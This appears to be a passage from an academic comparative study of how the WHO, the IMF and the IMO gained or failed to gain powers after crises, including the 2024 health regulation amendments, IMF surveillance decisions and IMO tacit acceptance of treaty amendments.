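On 31 December 2019 the WHO found a public notice about pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China. The next day it used its power under the 2005 regulations to ask the Chinese government to verify the report. China replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. Tedros declared one on 30 January, when the WHO knew of 98 cases and no deaths outside China.

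The regulations therefore allowed the WHO to act on an unofficial report, question a powerful government and alert the world, but not to enter Wuhan uninvited or force China to hand over data. A full international mission arrived only in mid-February. The WHO also could not stop governments from closing their borders against its advice, and the regulations had no rules on sharing vaccines, which rich countries later bought up in advance.

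In May 2021 an independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded that Tedros could have declared the emergency at the committee's first meeting. But it also called February 2020 a lost month, because most governments waited instead of acting on the declaration. A slightly earlier declaration might have changed little if governments had ignored that too. The panel wanted to give the WHO the power to investigate outbreaks on site at short notice and to publish what it learned without a government's approval.

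### The 2024 amendments

Governments decided in 2022 to negotiate changes to the International Health Regulations. The United States had already proposed tighter deadlines for sharing information and a committee to monitor compliance. In May 2022 the World Health Assembly adopted only modest amendments, the most important of which let future changes take effect sooner. The main negotiations nearly collapsed, and the Assembly adopted a much-reduced package by consensus on 1 June 2024, the last day of its meeting.

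The best-known change is a new level of alert above the existing one. A "pandemic emergency" is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four further tests:

- It has spread widely in several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
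- It needs rapid, equitable and better coordinated international action.

Think Global Health, an online magazine, argues that the new emergency level did not change how the regulations work. It brings no extra powers or duties under them, and the Director-General could already declare an emergency over a pandemic, as happened in 2009 and 2020. Critics had long complained that the WHO had to choose between a full emergency and none at all. The Stocking panel had wanted a level below a full emergency, but governments rejected a graded, traffic-light system and added a level above it instead.

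The amendments also added equity and solidarity to the regulations' principles. The WHO must help countries get medical products in an emergency, and governments must support this work, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources". A new Coordinating Financial Mechanism is supposed to find money for poorer countries, although no country has to contribute. A committee of all the parties will meet every two years to discuss implementation. Its mandate is "facilitative and consultative in nature only", so it cannot penalise anyone.

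The marked-up text from the Council of the EU also shows smaller changes. Each country must name a national authority responsible for the regulations, in addition to the existing contact office. It must also develop the capacity to prevent, detect and report health threats. Think Global Health doubts that the new authority will help much, because it attributes governments' poor implementation of the regulations to political choices and lack of money, not to confusion about which office is responsible.

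Phelan and Gostin (2025) assess the amendments more favourably in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, calling them a crucial but incomplete step and the most significant reform since 2005. Both took part in the process, Phelan as an adviser to member states and Gostin on a WHO review committee. They list important gaps, including access to pathogen samples and clearer rules on travel restrictions. They also argue that members accepted a broad reading of the five subjects on which the WHO can make regulations by adding equity and financing. If they are right, later changes could go further without an amendment to the WHO's constitution.

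The amended regulations came into force on 19 September 2025. The regulations have 196 parties (WHO, *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force*, 2025). The United States sent its rejection on 18 July (New India Abroad, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, 2025), and Italy also refused (9colonne, *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*). US officials said the amendments threatened the country's right to set its own health policy. That is hard to reconcile with the text, which Think Global Health had called a win for American diplomacy a year earlier because it left US obligations almost unchanged. The opt-out procedure limited the damage, because one government's refusal could not stop the rules from applying to the others.

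### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

Governments negotiated a separate pandemic treaty at the same time but missed their first deadline in May 2024. The NUS Centre for International Law (2024) attributes this to disagreements between richer and poorer countries over issues such as intellectual property, technology transfer and pathogen sharing. The Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to none with 11 abstentions. The United States did not take part.

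The agreement will bind only countries that ratify it, and it states that the WHO's secretariat gains no power to order travel bans, vaccinations or lockdowns. It needs 60 ratifications to take effect, and countries cannot begin to ratify it until they agree on an annex, which negotiators have been discussing since July 2025.

The annex is supposed to create a system for pathogen access and benefit-sharing. A country that found a dangerous pathogen would share samples and genetic data through laboratories and databases, and manufacturers that used them would provide benefits in return. In a pandemic emergency, participating companies would aim to make 20 percent of their relevant vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO, at least half of it as a donation. The new alert level has no practical consequence under the regulations alone, but this system would give it one.

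Poorer countries also have the most bargaining power here, because companies need pathogens that often emerge in those countries. Indonesia withheld bird flu samples in 2006 because it had no assurance of access to the resulting vaccines. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reported in September that governments from several regions now insist that companies sign binding contracts. African governments have proposed that samples and data remain with the countries or regions that supplied them. A company would need one agreement with the supplier and another with the WHO.

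One argument against such strict conditions is that companies may be able to get the genetic sequences elsewhere. At the November 2026 talks, Pakistan replied that availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access, according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). Pakistan also said countries will share quickly if they can see what they get in return. If companies can easily get the data elsewhere, they have less reason to join a strict system, but a loose one would give countries less reason to share.

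Basic questions were still open that autumn. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes September talks on which pathogens the system covers, what a country must do when it finds one, and which laboratories and databases can take part. Delegates reported some convergence but no consensus, and some saw no reason to rush. In November, Tedros urged negotiators to accept a workable system that they could strengthen later. They now aim to finish in time for the Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026), more than seven years after the COVID-19 emergency began.

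### The US withdrawal

President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. US officials accused the organization of ignoring a warning from Taiwan about the Wuhan outbreak. Phelan and Gostin point out that leaving the WHO is legally separate from ceasing to be a party to the health regulations, so the regulations may still bind the United States.

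The United States had been the WHO's largest donor, and other countries also cut their contributions, so the WHO reduced its base budget for 2026–27 by 21 percent, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and merged its 76 headquarters departments into 34. It lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had in early 2025, about a quarter. These figures come from *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk that draws on Reuters and South Korean coverage.

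China is now the largest payer of compulsory contributions to the WHO, but its voluntary giving stayed low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025 China promised $500 million over five years, but 17 months later there was no public record of specific payments, according to the same article.

Members had already agreed in 2022 to make the WHO's income more secure by raising compulsory contributions in stages until these covered half of the base budget. They approved increases of 20 percent in 2023 and again in 2025. This was probably the most useful financial reform after COVID-19, but it came too late to offset the loss of the largest donor. In September 2026 Tedros denied that the WHO was in crisis and said there would be no new wave of budget cuts, RIA Novosti reported.

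### Ebola again, in 2026

In May 2026 Ebola broke out in the eastern DRC's Ituri province and spread to Uganda. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare type with no approved vaccine or treatment. Tedros declared an international emergency on 17 May, when there were only ten laboratory-confirmed cases across the two countries and 246 suspected ones in Ituri (WHO, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). Anderson (2026) reported for Health Policy Watch that this was the first time a Director-General had done so before convening the emergency committee. In 2022 Tedros had also declared an emergency over mpox although his committee was divided. Both decisions suggest that the Director-General's discretion to declare emergencies has survived the criticism and may have grown through use.

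The virus had probably been spreading for about two months by then. Standard tests were designed for a more common type of Ebola, and samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to the only laboratory in the country that could identify this one. When US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the WHO "a little late", Tedros replied that the organization supports national surveillance but does not replace it. He would not blame US funding cuts, and said conflict was a more basic problem. National surveillance is one of the core capacities that the 2005 regulations had left unfunded.

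In June, the WHO and Africa's public health agency announced a $518 million Ebola response plan (The Straits Times, *WHO announces $668 million six-month plan to fight Ebola*, 2026; the title uses Singapore dollars). By mid-July the WHO had less than half the money it needed, according to CNA's *WHO says it has less than half funding needed to fight Ebola* (2026). The Pandemic Fund, which was set up after COVID-19 and is hosted by the World Bank, made up to $220.6 million available (allAfrica, *Pandemic Fund Announces Emergency Funding for Ebola Response*, 2026). Donors had thus created another source of emergency money outside the WHO's control.

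Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July when the emergency committee met in August (WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026)). That month Tedros decided that the epidemic still did not qualify as a pandemic emergency. In the DRC the epidemic kept growing, and by 17 November it had caused more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO, 2026). The two countries were subject to the same regulations and received the same early alarm, so security and national health systems probably explain much of the difference.

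The WHO advised every country to keep its borders open, but the United States banned entry for citizens of the DRC, Uganda and Sudan, so a country that reports an outbreak still risks travel restrictions.

### How much the WHO gained

Think Global Health makes the best case that the WHO came out of these failures stronger than it appears. Reopening the International Health Regulations was risky, because governments could have removed the WHO's right to use unofficial reports or to declare an emergency against a country's wishes. They kept both powers, even while many politicians were attacking the organization as a threat to sovereignty. But in *New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, written for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, Munoz Tellez (2025) concludes that the 2024 changes gave the WHO no new powers.

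| Weakness | Proposed remedy | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing alarm | A lower, earlier level of alert | Added a higher level in 2024 |
| No money ready for outbreaks | $100 million contingency fund, proposed in 2011 | Created it in 2015; donations fell short |
| No right to visit an outbreak | Access at short notice | Nothing |
| Unequal access to vaccines | Firm duties to share | Weak duties in 2024; annex to the Pandemic Agreement unfinished |
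| Unjustified travel bans | Disincentives for governments that impose them | Nothing |
| No check on compliance | A compliance committee | A committee without powers to penalise |

The more sceptical reading is better on access, money and enforcement. The WHO gained its strongest new capacity after Ebola, when governments agreed that it needed people and cash in the field and they could provide both through ordinary Assembly decisions. COVID-19 was a far bigger shock, but it left governments more divided. Richer countries mainly wanted faster information about outbreaks, while poorer ones wanted vaccines and money. Governments delegated little, as Hawkins and colleagues would expect given such divisions.

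## Widening powers by board decision: IMF surveillance after the Asian and 2008 crises

The WHO's members spent about two years negotiating the 2024 amendments to the health regulations and gave the organization hardly any new power. The IMF's members widened its role after the Asian and 2008 financial crises, mostly through votes of its Executive Board, whose roughly two dozen directors together represent every member state. Members also tried and failed to give the IMF a major new power by amending its founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement.

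An ordinary Board decision needs a majority of the votes cast, and votes are weighted mainly by each country's financial stake, although directors usually look for consensus. An amendment to the IMF's Articles of Agreement needs the approval of three-fifths of the members, holding 85 percent of the votes. The United States holds more than 15 percent, so it can block any amendment alone.

### How surveillance works

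Surveillance is the IMF's regular review of its members' policies and the world economy. It rests on the new Article IV, which members adopted after fixed exchange rates ended. The amendment that introduced this article took effect in 1978, and the Congressional Research Service's *International Monetary Fund (IMF) Reform* describes it as the only comprehensive rewrite of the Articles so far. The Board had already set out how surveillance would work in a decision of April 1977. Governments were to avoid manipulating their exchange rates, intervene when currency markets became disorderly, and consider other countries' interests when intervening.

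The IMF's main surveillance tool is the Article IV consultation. A staff team visits a country, usually once a year, collects data and discusses policy with officials, according to an IMF release reprinted by Disruption Banking. The team then writes a report for the Board. Under the IMF's *Decision on Bilateral and Multilateral Surveillance* (2012), the Board should reach its conclusions within 65 days of the end of the discussions, or within three months for poorer countries that qualify for cheap loans.

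Countries are legally required to consult with the IMF, but the usual penalty for avoiding consultation is mild. The IMF names them on a public list once their consultations are more than 18 months late (IMF 2025).

### Data standards and voluntary assessments

In December 1994 Mexico devalued the peso and soon came close to running out of foreign currency. Investors had little warning because the government published its reserves only a few times a year. The IMF responded in 1996 with the Special Data Dissemination Standard, for countries that borrow on international markets. Subscription was voluntary, but subscribers had to publish certain statistics on a fixed timetable.

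The standard did not yet cover the figures that mattered most in the next crisis. In July 1997 Thailand gave up defending the baht, and panic spread to Indonesia and South Korea. Thailand's central bank still reported more than $30 billion in reserves, but this figure did not reflect the roughly $23 billion of foreign currency it had promised in forward contracts. South Korea had deposited much of its reserves with foreign branches of its own banks, which could not easily pay them back. In 1999 the Board tightened the standard to require subscribers to disclose commitments like Thailand's.

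In 2004 the Board also lengthened the list of data that every member must give the IMF. The new list was binding without an amendment to the Articles, because they already allowed the IMF to require whatever information it needed.

The Asian crisis had also exposed weak banking supervision. In 1999 the IMF and the World Bank started the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), which sends a team to test how a country's banks would cope with a shock and examine how well the authorities supervise them. The IMF's *Performance of the FSAP in the Current Financial Crisis*, a review by an outside consultant, traces the programme largely to the crises of the 1990s, which, unlike earlier ones, had started mostly in the financial sector. The IMF and the World Bank also began publishing reports on how far countries followed international standards in areas such as accounting and bank supervision.

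Participation was voluntary. More than three-quarters of the IMF's members had volunteered for an FSAP assessment by 2010, according to the IMF (2010). But when the 2008 crisis began in the United States, neither that country nor China had completed one.

### The failed amendment on capital movements

The IMF has long had jurisdiction over payments for trade and other current transactions, so members may not restrict them without IMF approval. The IMF's Articles of Agreement leave governments free to control capital movements, such as foreign loans and purchases of shares. In the 1990s IMF officials wanted to change this. A 2005 report by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office distinguished between making free capital movement one of the IMF's purposes, which would let the IMF promote it, and giving the IMF jurisdiction over capital movements, which would also let it hold members to rules.

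In April 1997, before the Asian crisis, the IMF's main ministerial committee largely agreed that the organization should pursue free movement of capital. The G-77's *IMF mandate expanded, but disputes surround money* (1997) reported this as though the new mandate already existed. On 21 September, eleven weeks after Thailand floated the baht, the committee met in Hong Kong and declared that it was "time to add a new chapter to the Bretton Woods agreement" (IMF's *Liberalization of Capital Movements under an Amendment of the Articles* (1997)). According to the IMF, Managing Director Michel Camdessus told the meeting that the amendment would make liberalizing capital movements a purpose of the IMF and give it "appropriate jurisdiction".

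That month Stanley Fischer, Camdessus's deputy, made the case in a speech, *Asia and the IMF*. Net foreign capital flows to developing countries had reached $235 billion in 1996, and Fischer thought the benefits of openness outweighed the risks. He accepted that countries had to strengthen their financial systems first, but he argued that an amendment was the best way to make the process orderly and that the recent turmoil was no reason to delay.

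The turmoil got much worse that autumn. Britain still backed the amendment the following spring, but there were disputes over what it should cover, which the Bretton Woods Project, a British group that monitors the IMF critically, described in *UK pushing controversial new IMF powers* (1998). One was whether a limit on foreign ownership of domestic companies would count as a restriction on capital. Philippe Maystadt, the Belgian chair of the ministerial committee, favoured liberalisation but was open to permanent controls on short-term money, like those in Chile. Even the British government accepted that such controls could sometimes help. Leading Democrats in the US Congress opposed the amendment while the IMF needed Congress to approve new funds. By the end of 1999 ministers had stopped pursuing it.

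No text of the amendment ever reached a vote, so the 85 percent threshold was not what defeated it. The crisis had strengthened the case for checking banks, which helped the FSAP, but it had weakened the case for making capital controls harder to use, as the amendment would have done. The amendment would also have taken a freedom away from governments, while participation in the FSAP was voluntary.

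The IMF can still advise governments on capital flows through surveillance. Under the 2012 decision, it may hold a discussion with a government that has introduced new capital controls for balance of payments reasons. It can advise against the controls but cannot forbid them.

### The 2007 decision and the dispute with China

By the mid-2000s the United States was complaining that China kept its currency cheap to help its exporters, and that the IMF was doing too little about it. The IMF's Articles of Agreement prohibit manipulating exchange rates to gain an unfair advantage, but the IMF has to establish the government's purpose. Under its current guidance, it must find that a policy was aimed at the exchange rate and affected it. To find an unfair advantage, it must also conclude that the government wanted an undervalued currency to increase net exports. The government gets the benefit of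 any reasonable doubt, and the IMF has never formally found that a member broke the rule.

In June 2007 the Board replaced the 1977 decision with one that relied less on motive. The Board added a principle that members should avoid exchange rate policies that cause external instability, whatever their intention, and told staff to look for "fundamental exchange rate misalignment". China's central bank publicly expressed reservations. The IMF completed no consultation with China between the summer of 2006 and July 2009, and it completed the July 2009 consultation only after dropping the requirement that staff use the disputed label.

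The state-power account explains why the Board adopted the decision better than it explains what followed. The United States got much of the wording it wanted, but China was large enough to resist.

### Why the IMF did not warn of the 2008 crisis

While the IMF and China argued about exchange rates, greater risks were building in American and European banks. Losses on US mortgages began to spread in 2007, and by the autumn of 2008 several of the world's largest banks had failed or needed rescue.

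The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of Run-Up to Crisis* (2011) covers surveillance from 2004 to 2007 and concludes that the IMF fell short in warning its members and that its main message was overconfident. The office blamed "a high degree of groupthink, intellectual capture" and a general belief that a major crisis in large advanced economies was unlikely, as quoted in Tax Research UK's *Neoliberal groupthink meant the IMF didn’t see the crisis coming* (2011). It also criticised the IMF's analysis for relying on traditional macroeconomics and missing much of what was happening inside the financial system. The IMF's head, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, called the failure to warn early and effectively a "humbling fact", according to Institutional Investor's *Financial Crisis Post Mortem*.

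IMF staff replied that they had mentioned many of the weaknesses in their reports on Britain and the United States but had misjudged how important they were to the wider system (IMF (2011)). This reply is a partial defence at best. It also suggests that a lack of legal powers was not the main problem, since the IMF already had the right to discuss financial policy with both governments every year. According to the theory of bureaucratic culture, a shared outlook should push staff towards new tasks, but here it seems to have stopped them from using the access they had.

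### Money without an amendment

Governments acted on lending before surveillance. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20 agreed to treble the IMF's lending resources to $750 billion. Members could lend the IMF the money, so nobody had to wait for an amendment. The permanent increase in members' quotas, the subscriptions that also determine most of their votes, was part of the December 2010 reform. It took until 2016 because members had tied it to an amendment on how they choose the Board.

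An older amendment shows even more clearly how slow that route can be. At the 1997 Hong Kong meetings, members approved an amendment allowing a one-time distribution of special drawing rights, a reserve asset that the IMF creates and that members can exchange for currency. The amendment did not take effect until August 2009, after the United States accepted it.

### Compulsory financial assessments

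The Board then turned to the FSAP, which was legally technical assistance that a country could decline. In April 2010 it agreed in principle to consider making the stability part compulsory for countries with systemically important financial sectors, and it adopted the change on 21 September. Like ICAO, the IMF moved from voluntary to mandatory checks, but only for the countries whose troubles were most likely to spread.

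Staff ranked 191 economies by the size of their financial sectors and their links to other countries. The 25 they selected accounted for almost 90 percent of the global financial system. Britain ranked first. The United States had the largest financial sector but ranked third, because its cross-border links were weaker.

An assessment has three parts:

- the main near-term risks to financial stability, including stress tests
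- the quality of supervision and of other policies meant to keep the system stable
- the authorities' ability to manage a crisis, for example through deposit insurance and plans for failing banks

The decision's legal basis was the existing duty to consult under Article IV. According to the amended text in the IMF's *2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review* (2021), a selected member "shall engage" in an assessment, yet the decision "does not impose new obligations". The IMF reasons that members already had to consult on financial policies and that the Board was only specifying how. This reasoning is legally consistent, but a country on the list could decline an assessment in August 2010 and had to take part a month later, though it still had no duty to follow the recommendations.

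Directors disagreed mainly about how often assessments should take place. A number wanted them every three years, but most accepted every five, according to the IMF's *Public Information Notice (PIN) No. 10/135* (2010). Most of the 25 jurisdictions covered by the rule also belonged to the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators and finance officials. Its members had already promised to undergo an assessment every five years, so the compulsory rule added little to their existing commitments. Assessments of how well countries followed detailed financial standards stayed voluntary.

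The Board later widened the rule without much controversy. It raised the number of jurisdictions covered to 29 in 2013, after giving more weight to how a crisis can spread across borders, and to 47 in 2021, according to the IMF's *Mandatory Financial Stability Assessments under the FSAP*. Fifteen of the 47 need an assessment only every ten years, according to the IMF's *2021 FSAP Review* (2021).

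Compliance with the rule has been good. *IMF Broadens Financial Surveillance* reported after the 2013 review that 24 of the original 25 had undergone an assessment or soon would. But compliance does not guarantee a good assessment. In 2006 the IMF gave a largely favourable account of Ireland's banks, which needed an enormous rescue two years later.

### The Integrated Surveillance Decision

The 2008 crisis had also shown how much one country's policies could harm others, but the IMF's annual consultations concentrated on whether a government's policies were good for its own stability. According to an IMF staff paper, the ministerial committee and the G20 both called in late 2011 for a framework linking these consultations to the IMF's oversight of the world economy. Board directors with enough votes to delay the change initially opposed it, and a discussion planned for early 2012 had still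 not taken place by the end of May (Bretton Woods Project, *IMF surveillance not yet integrated*, 2012).

The Board adopted the Integrated Surveillance Decision on 18 July 2012, replacing the 2007 decision. Annual consultations must now cover the effects of a country's policies on others if those effects could significantly disturb the international monetary system. For example, if the United States raised interest rates to control inflation and money then poured out of poorer countries, the IMF could discuss this with American officials and suggest another policy that would serve the United States equally well and do less damage abroad. But the IMF "may not and will not require a member to change its policies" for the sake of the wider system.

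The decision also added a principle that members should avoid domestic policies that cause instability at home. Like most of the other principles, this is a recommendation, and a country that ignores it is not presumed to have broken the Articles. The decision widened the subjects the IMF could raise, but its drafters repeatedly ruled out any new duty for members, possibly because the early opposition left them no choice.

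| Step | Legal route | Effect on members |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of exchange rates, 1978 | Amendment, with details in a 1977 Board decision | Duty to consult and to avoid manipulation |
| Data standards, 1996 and 1999 | Board decisions | Binding only on subscribers |
| FSAP, 1999 | Board and World Bank initiative | Voluntary |
| Jurisdiction over capital movements, 1997–99 | Amendment | Abandoned |
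| New exchange rate principle, 2007 | Board decision | A recommendation |
| Larger lending resources, 2009 | Loans from members | More money available to borrowers |
| Larger quotas, agreed 2010 | Vote of all members, tied to an amendment | In force in 2016 |
| Compulsory assessments, 2010 | Board decision | Duty to take part, but not to follow the advice |
| Integrated surveillance, 2012 | Board decision | More subjects for discussion |

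The Board could go this far partly because Article IV is broadly worded and the Board can interpret the Articles itself, subject to appeal to the Board of Governors, on which every member sits. The IAEA's secretariat had been reluctant to interpret its safeguards agreements broadly because each was a contract with a particular state, whereas the IMF has one treaty for all its members. The directors who reinterpreted that treaty also represent the states it binds, so deliberate delegation describes these changes better than agency slack does.

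### Whether governments listen

The IMF has far more influence over countries that borrow from it. It pays out a loan in instalments and can withhold the next one if the government has not met the conditions, as Greece found when dealing with the Troika. The Bretton Woods Project's *Revamped IMF surveillance* (2012) points out that surveillance is the IMF's main way to criticise or advise a country without a loan. The same advice on a budget deficit might be a loan condition for Pakistan but only a suggestion for the United States.

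Publicity gives the IMF's advice to non-borrowers some weight. Since 2004 the IMF has published its consultation reports unless the government objects, so investors and opposition politicians can use them. But it is hard to tell how often this changes policy. According to Board minutes, IMF directors noted in 2021 that governments had implemented most FSAP recommendations, and that progress was harder where there were political obstacles or officials disagreed on technical grounds. This is encouraging, but a simple count gives minor rule changes the same weight as major reforms, and governments might have made some of the changes anyway. A better test would compare how policy changed after an assessment with how it changed in similar countries without one.

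The largest economies seem to be the hardest to influence. In *The IMF's policy advice needs a louder voice*, Mühleisen (2026), a former IMF official, argues that these economies have not paid enough attention even to well-founded advice. The article gives two examples from 2026. IMF staff estimated that China's currency might be undervalued by 12 to 21 percent, and they called the path of US public debt "a growing global stability risk". Neither finding appeared in the managing director's main speech before that spring's meetings or in the IMF's main report on the world economy.

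Part of the problem may lie within the IMF. Mühleisen cites the IMF's own evaluators, who reported in 2011 and 2014 that staff tended to soften their reviews of large economies and that career incentives rewarded conformity. The 2012 decision requires similar treatment for members in similar circumstances. The requirement to undergo assessments falls more heavily on rich countries, but it does not ensure that the reviews are frank.

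### The 2026 review

The IMF reviewed its surveillance again in 2026, following criticism from the United States, its largest shareholder. In April 2025, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused it of mission creep because of its work on climate change, gender and social issues. The United States still wanted tougher surveillance, mainly of China. At the October 2025 meetings, China called for closer surveillance of how countries' domestic policies affect others, and Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair’s statement analysis Annual Meetings 2025* (2025) interprets this as a clear reference to American tariffs.

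Other members wanted the IMF to look at newer risks. The chair's statement from the ministerial committee's April meeting listed artificial intelligence, digital assets and financial firms other than banks as possible threats to financial stability that needed closer surveillance (IMF (2026)).

The Board concluded the review on 17 September, according to *Memo to Silvana Tenreyro* (McIntire, 2026). The following month Bessent said that the IMF was "getting back to basics", with more attention to trade and payments imbalances, poor countries' debts and the riskiest financial sectors. He wanted it to go further on exchange rates and on government policies that distort trade, and warned that the IMF would otherwise "risk being sidelined" (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026)). The United States was asking the IMF to do less in some areas and to use its oldest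 surveillance power, over exchange rates, more forcefully, neither of which needed an amendment.

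## Rules that take effect unless states object: the IMO after Torrey Canyon and 9/11

While the IMF's members mostly avoided amending their treaty, the IMO's members sped up treaty changes. Since the 1970s they have made most changes to their technical rules by tacit acceptance, which treats a government's silence as consent. They adopted the procedure while the IMO was expanding from safety into pollution, and later used it for port security and compulsory audits.

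The organization began work in 1959 as the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, a name it kept until 1982. Its main task was safety at sea, chiefly through the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which governments first agreed after the Titanic sank. It also took over a 1954 convention that restricted where tankers could discharge oily waste but had no provisions for dealing with a loaded tanker that ran aground.

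### The Torrey Canyon

The tanker Torrey Canyon struck a reef between the Isles of Scilly and Land's End on 18 March 1967, carrying 119,328 tons of crude oil, according to *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*. Rares (2017) calls the wreck the world's first major oil tanker disaster in *Ships that Changed the Law*. Oil washed up in Cornwall and Brittany. According to ITOPF's *TORREY CANYON, United Kingdom, 1967*, much of the harm to wildlife came from the toxic detergents used to disperse the oil.

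When salvage failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. MarineLink's *Grounding of the Supertanker Torrey Canyon* calls this a radical decision, because the wreck lay outside Britain's territorial sea, which then extended only three miles. The ship was registered in Liberia, and a ship on the high seas is normally under the jurisdiction of only the country whose flag it flies, so it was unclear whether Britain could lawfully destroy it to protect its own coast.

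It was also unclear who should pay. Shipping law had settled rules for collisions, where the losses usually fall on the ships, their cargo and the people on board. IMO's *Liability and compensation* points out that an oil spill can do enormous damage to people who have nothing to do with the voyage. Rares explains that those people had to find a court with jurisdiction and a legal ground for their claim, and that the shipowner could then limit its liability. The Torrey Canyon's owner, a Bermudian company, asked an American court to limit its liability to $50, the value of the one surviving lifeboat. Britain gained some leverage by having a sister ship arrested in Singapore. In 1969 the owner settled with Britain and France for £3 million.

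### Three treaties about intervention and payment

The IMO's Council held an emergency session in May 1967 and set up a temporary committee on the legal questions, which IMO says soon became permanent. Governments then agreed on three treaties:

- The Intervention Convention of 1969 lets a coastal state act against a foreign ship on the high seas after an accident, if pollution poses a grave and imminent danger to its coast. It must normally consult the flag state first, and its measures must be proportionate to the threat.
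- The Civil Liability Convention of 1969 makes the shipowner liable without proof of fault, with a few exceptions such as acts of war. In return the owner can limit its liability, originally to about $14 million at most. Larger tankers must carry insurance, and victims can sue in the country where the damage occurred.
- The Fund Convention of 1971 pays victims when the owner's share is not enough. The money comes from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea.

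These treaties settled both questions by giving rights to coastal states and duties to private companies. The IMO gained new subjects to work on and a legal committee, but no power to give orders to a ship or a government. The treaties took effect only between 1975 and 1978, because enough states first had to ratify them. In the meantime, tanker owners and oil companies ran voluntary compensation schemes.

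### MARPOL waits ten years

In November 1973 an IMO conference adopted a much broader treaty, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL), which covered oil, chemicals, sewage and garbage. That same month the Assembly set up the Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC), giving pollution its own committee alongside the one for safety.

MARPOL could take effect only after ratification by 15 states whose fleets together made up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. By 1976 only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had ratified it, and their combined fleets made up less than one percent of world tonnage. A major obstacle was that governments had to accept the rules on oil and chemicals together. Many were not ready for the chemical rules, which required ports to have facilities for receiving residues.

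A series of tanker accidents in and near American waters in the winter of 1976–77 revived the treaty. President Carter called for stricter standards, and the United States was ready to impose its own on foreign tankers if the IMO did not act. In February 1978 another conference adopted a protocol that absorbed the unratified convention, tightened the rules on tanker design and gave governments at least three more years to prepare for the chemical rules. A month later the Amoco Cadiz spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil off Brittany, which added to the pressure to ratify. MARPOL came into force in October 1983, more than 16 years after the Torrey Canyon spill.

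State power explains much of this, because shipping countries preferred a common rule to a separate American one. But the conference rejected the American request for double bottoms on new tankers and chose a cheaper design. The delay for chemicals probably mattered too, since it removed an objection unrelated to governments' fear of oil spills.

### How tacit acceptance works

Amendments to treaties took effect as slowly as new treaties. They usually needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, which IMO says was normally more than the number needed to bring the original treaty into force. For example, a treaty that started with 15 parties and grew to 90 would need 60 acceptances for each amendment. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS between 1966 and 1973, but none ever received enough acceptances to take effect.

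Governments therefore wrote a completely new SOLAS in 1974. It included the stalled amendments and a new procedure for future ones, according to UN Atlas of the Oceans' *SOLAS Convention*. For the technical rules in most of the annex, the procedure in Article VIII has four steps:

1. The Maritime Safety Committee, enlarged to include every party to SOLAS, adopts an amendment by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting.
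2. Governments have two years to object. The committee can set a different period, of at least one year, by the same majority.
3. The amendment fails if more than one-third of the parties object, or if objections come from parties whose fleets make up at least 50 percent of the world's gross tonnage. The treaty text on the legal database i-law gives these thresholds.
4. Otherwise it comes into force six months later for every party that has not objected.

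Changes to the articles of SOLAS, or to the general provisions in the first chapter of its annex, still need express acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. MARPOL also uses tacit acceptance for its technical annexes, but states have at least ten months to object. With the six-month wait that follows, amendments take at least 16 months from adoption to enter into force.

Two amendments show the difference in speed. In October 1969, governments amended the 1954 oil convention to tighten the limits on what tankers could discharge. Two-thirds of the parties had to accept the change, which came into force in January 1978, after eight years and three months. In April 1992, the Maritime Safety Committee amended the SOLAS chapter on ship construction and stability. Governments had about two years to object, and i-law records that Britain did so in December 1993. One objection was far too few to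 block the amendment, which came into force on 1 October 1994, after two and a half years. Under the old rule, dozens of governments would still have had to accept it.

| Change | Route | Agreed | In force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on tanker discharges | Acceptance by two-thirds | October 1969 | January 1978 | 8 years 3 months |
| MARPOL | New treaty | November 1973 | October 1983 | 9 years 11 months |
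| Ship construction and stability | Tacit acceptance | April 1992 | October 1994 | 2 years 6 months |
| Ship and port security | Tacit acceptance | December 2002 | July 2004 | 1 year 7 months |

Governments had to ratify the tacit acceptance procedure once before they could use it. The 1974 SOLAS, which contained it, came into force only in May 1980, so they could not have introduced the procedure in the middle of a crisis and used it straight away.

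An objecting state is not bound, but under MARPOL it gains little by objecting. Other parties treat it as a non-party for that amendment, and they must not treat non-parties' ships more favourably than their own. Its ships may therefore have to meet the new rule anyway when they enter foreign ports. Silence does not always mean consent, since a small government may have nobody to study dozens of technical amendments before the deadline.

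The tonnage threshold protects countries with large shipping registries. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world fleet, so with one or two other large registries they could block an amendment that every other country wanted.

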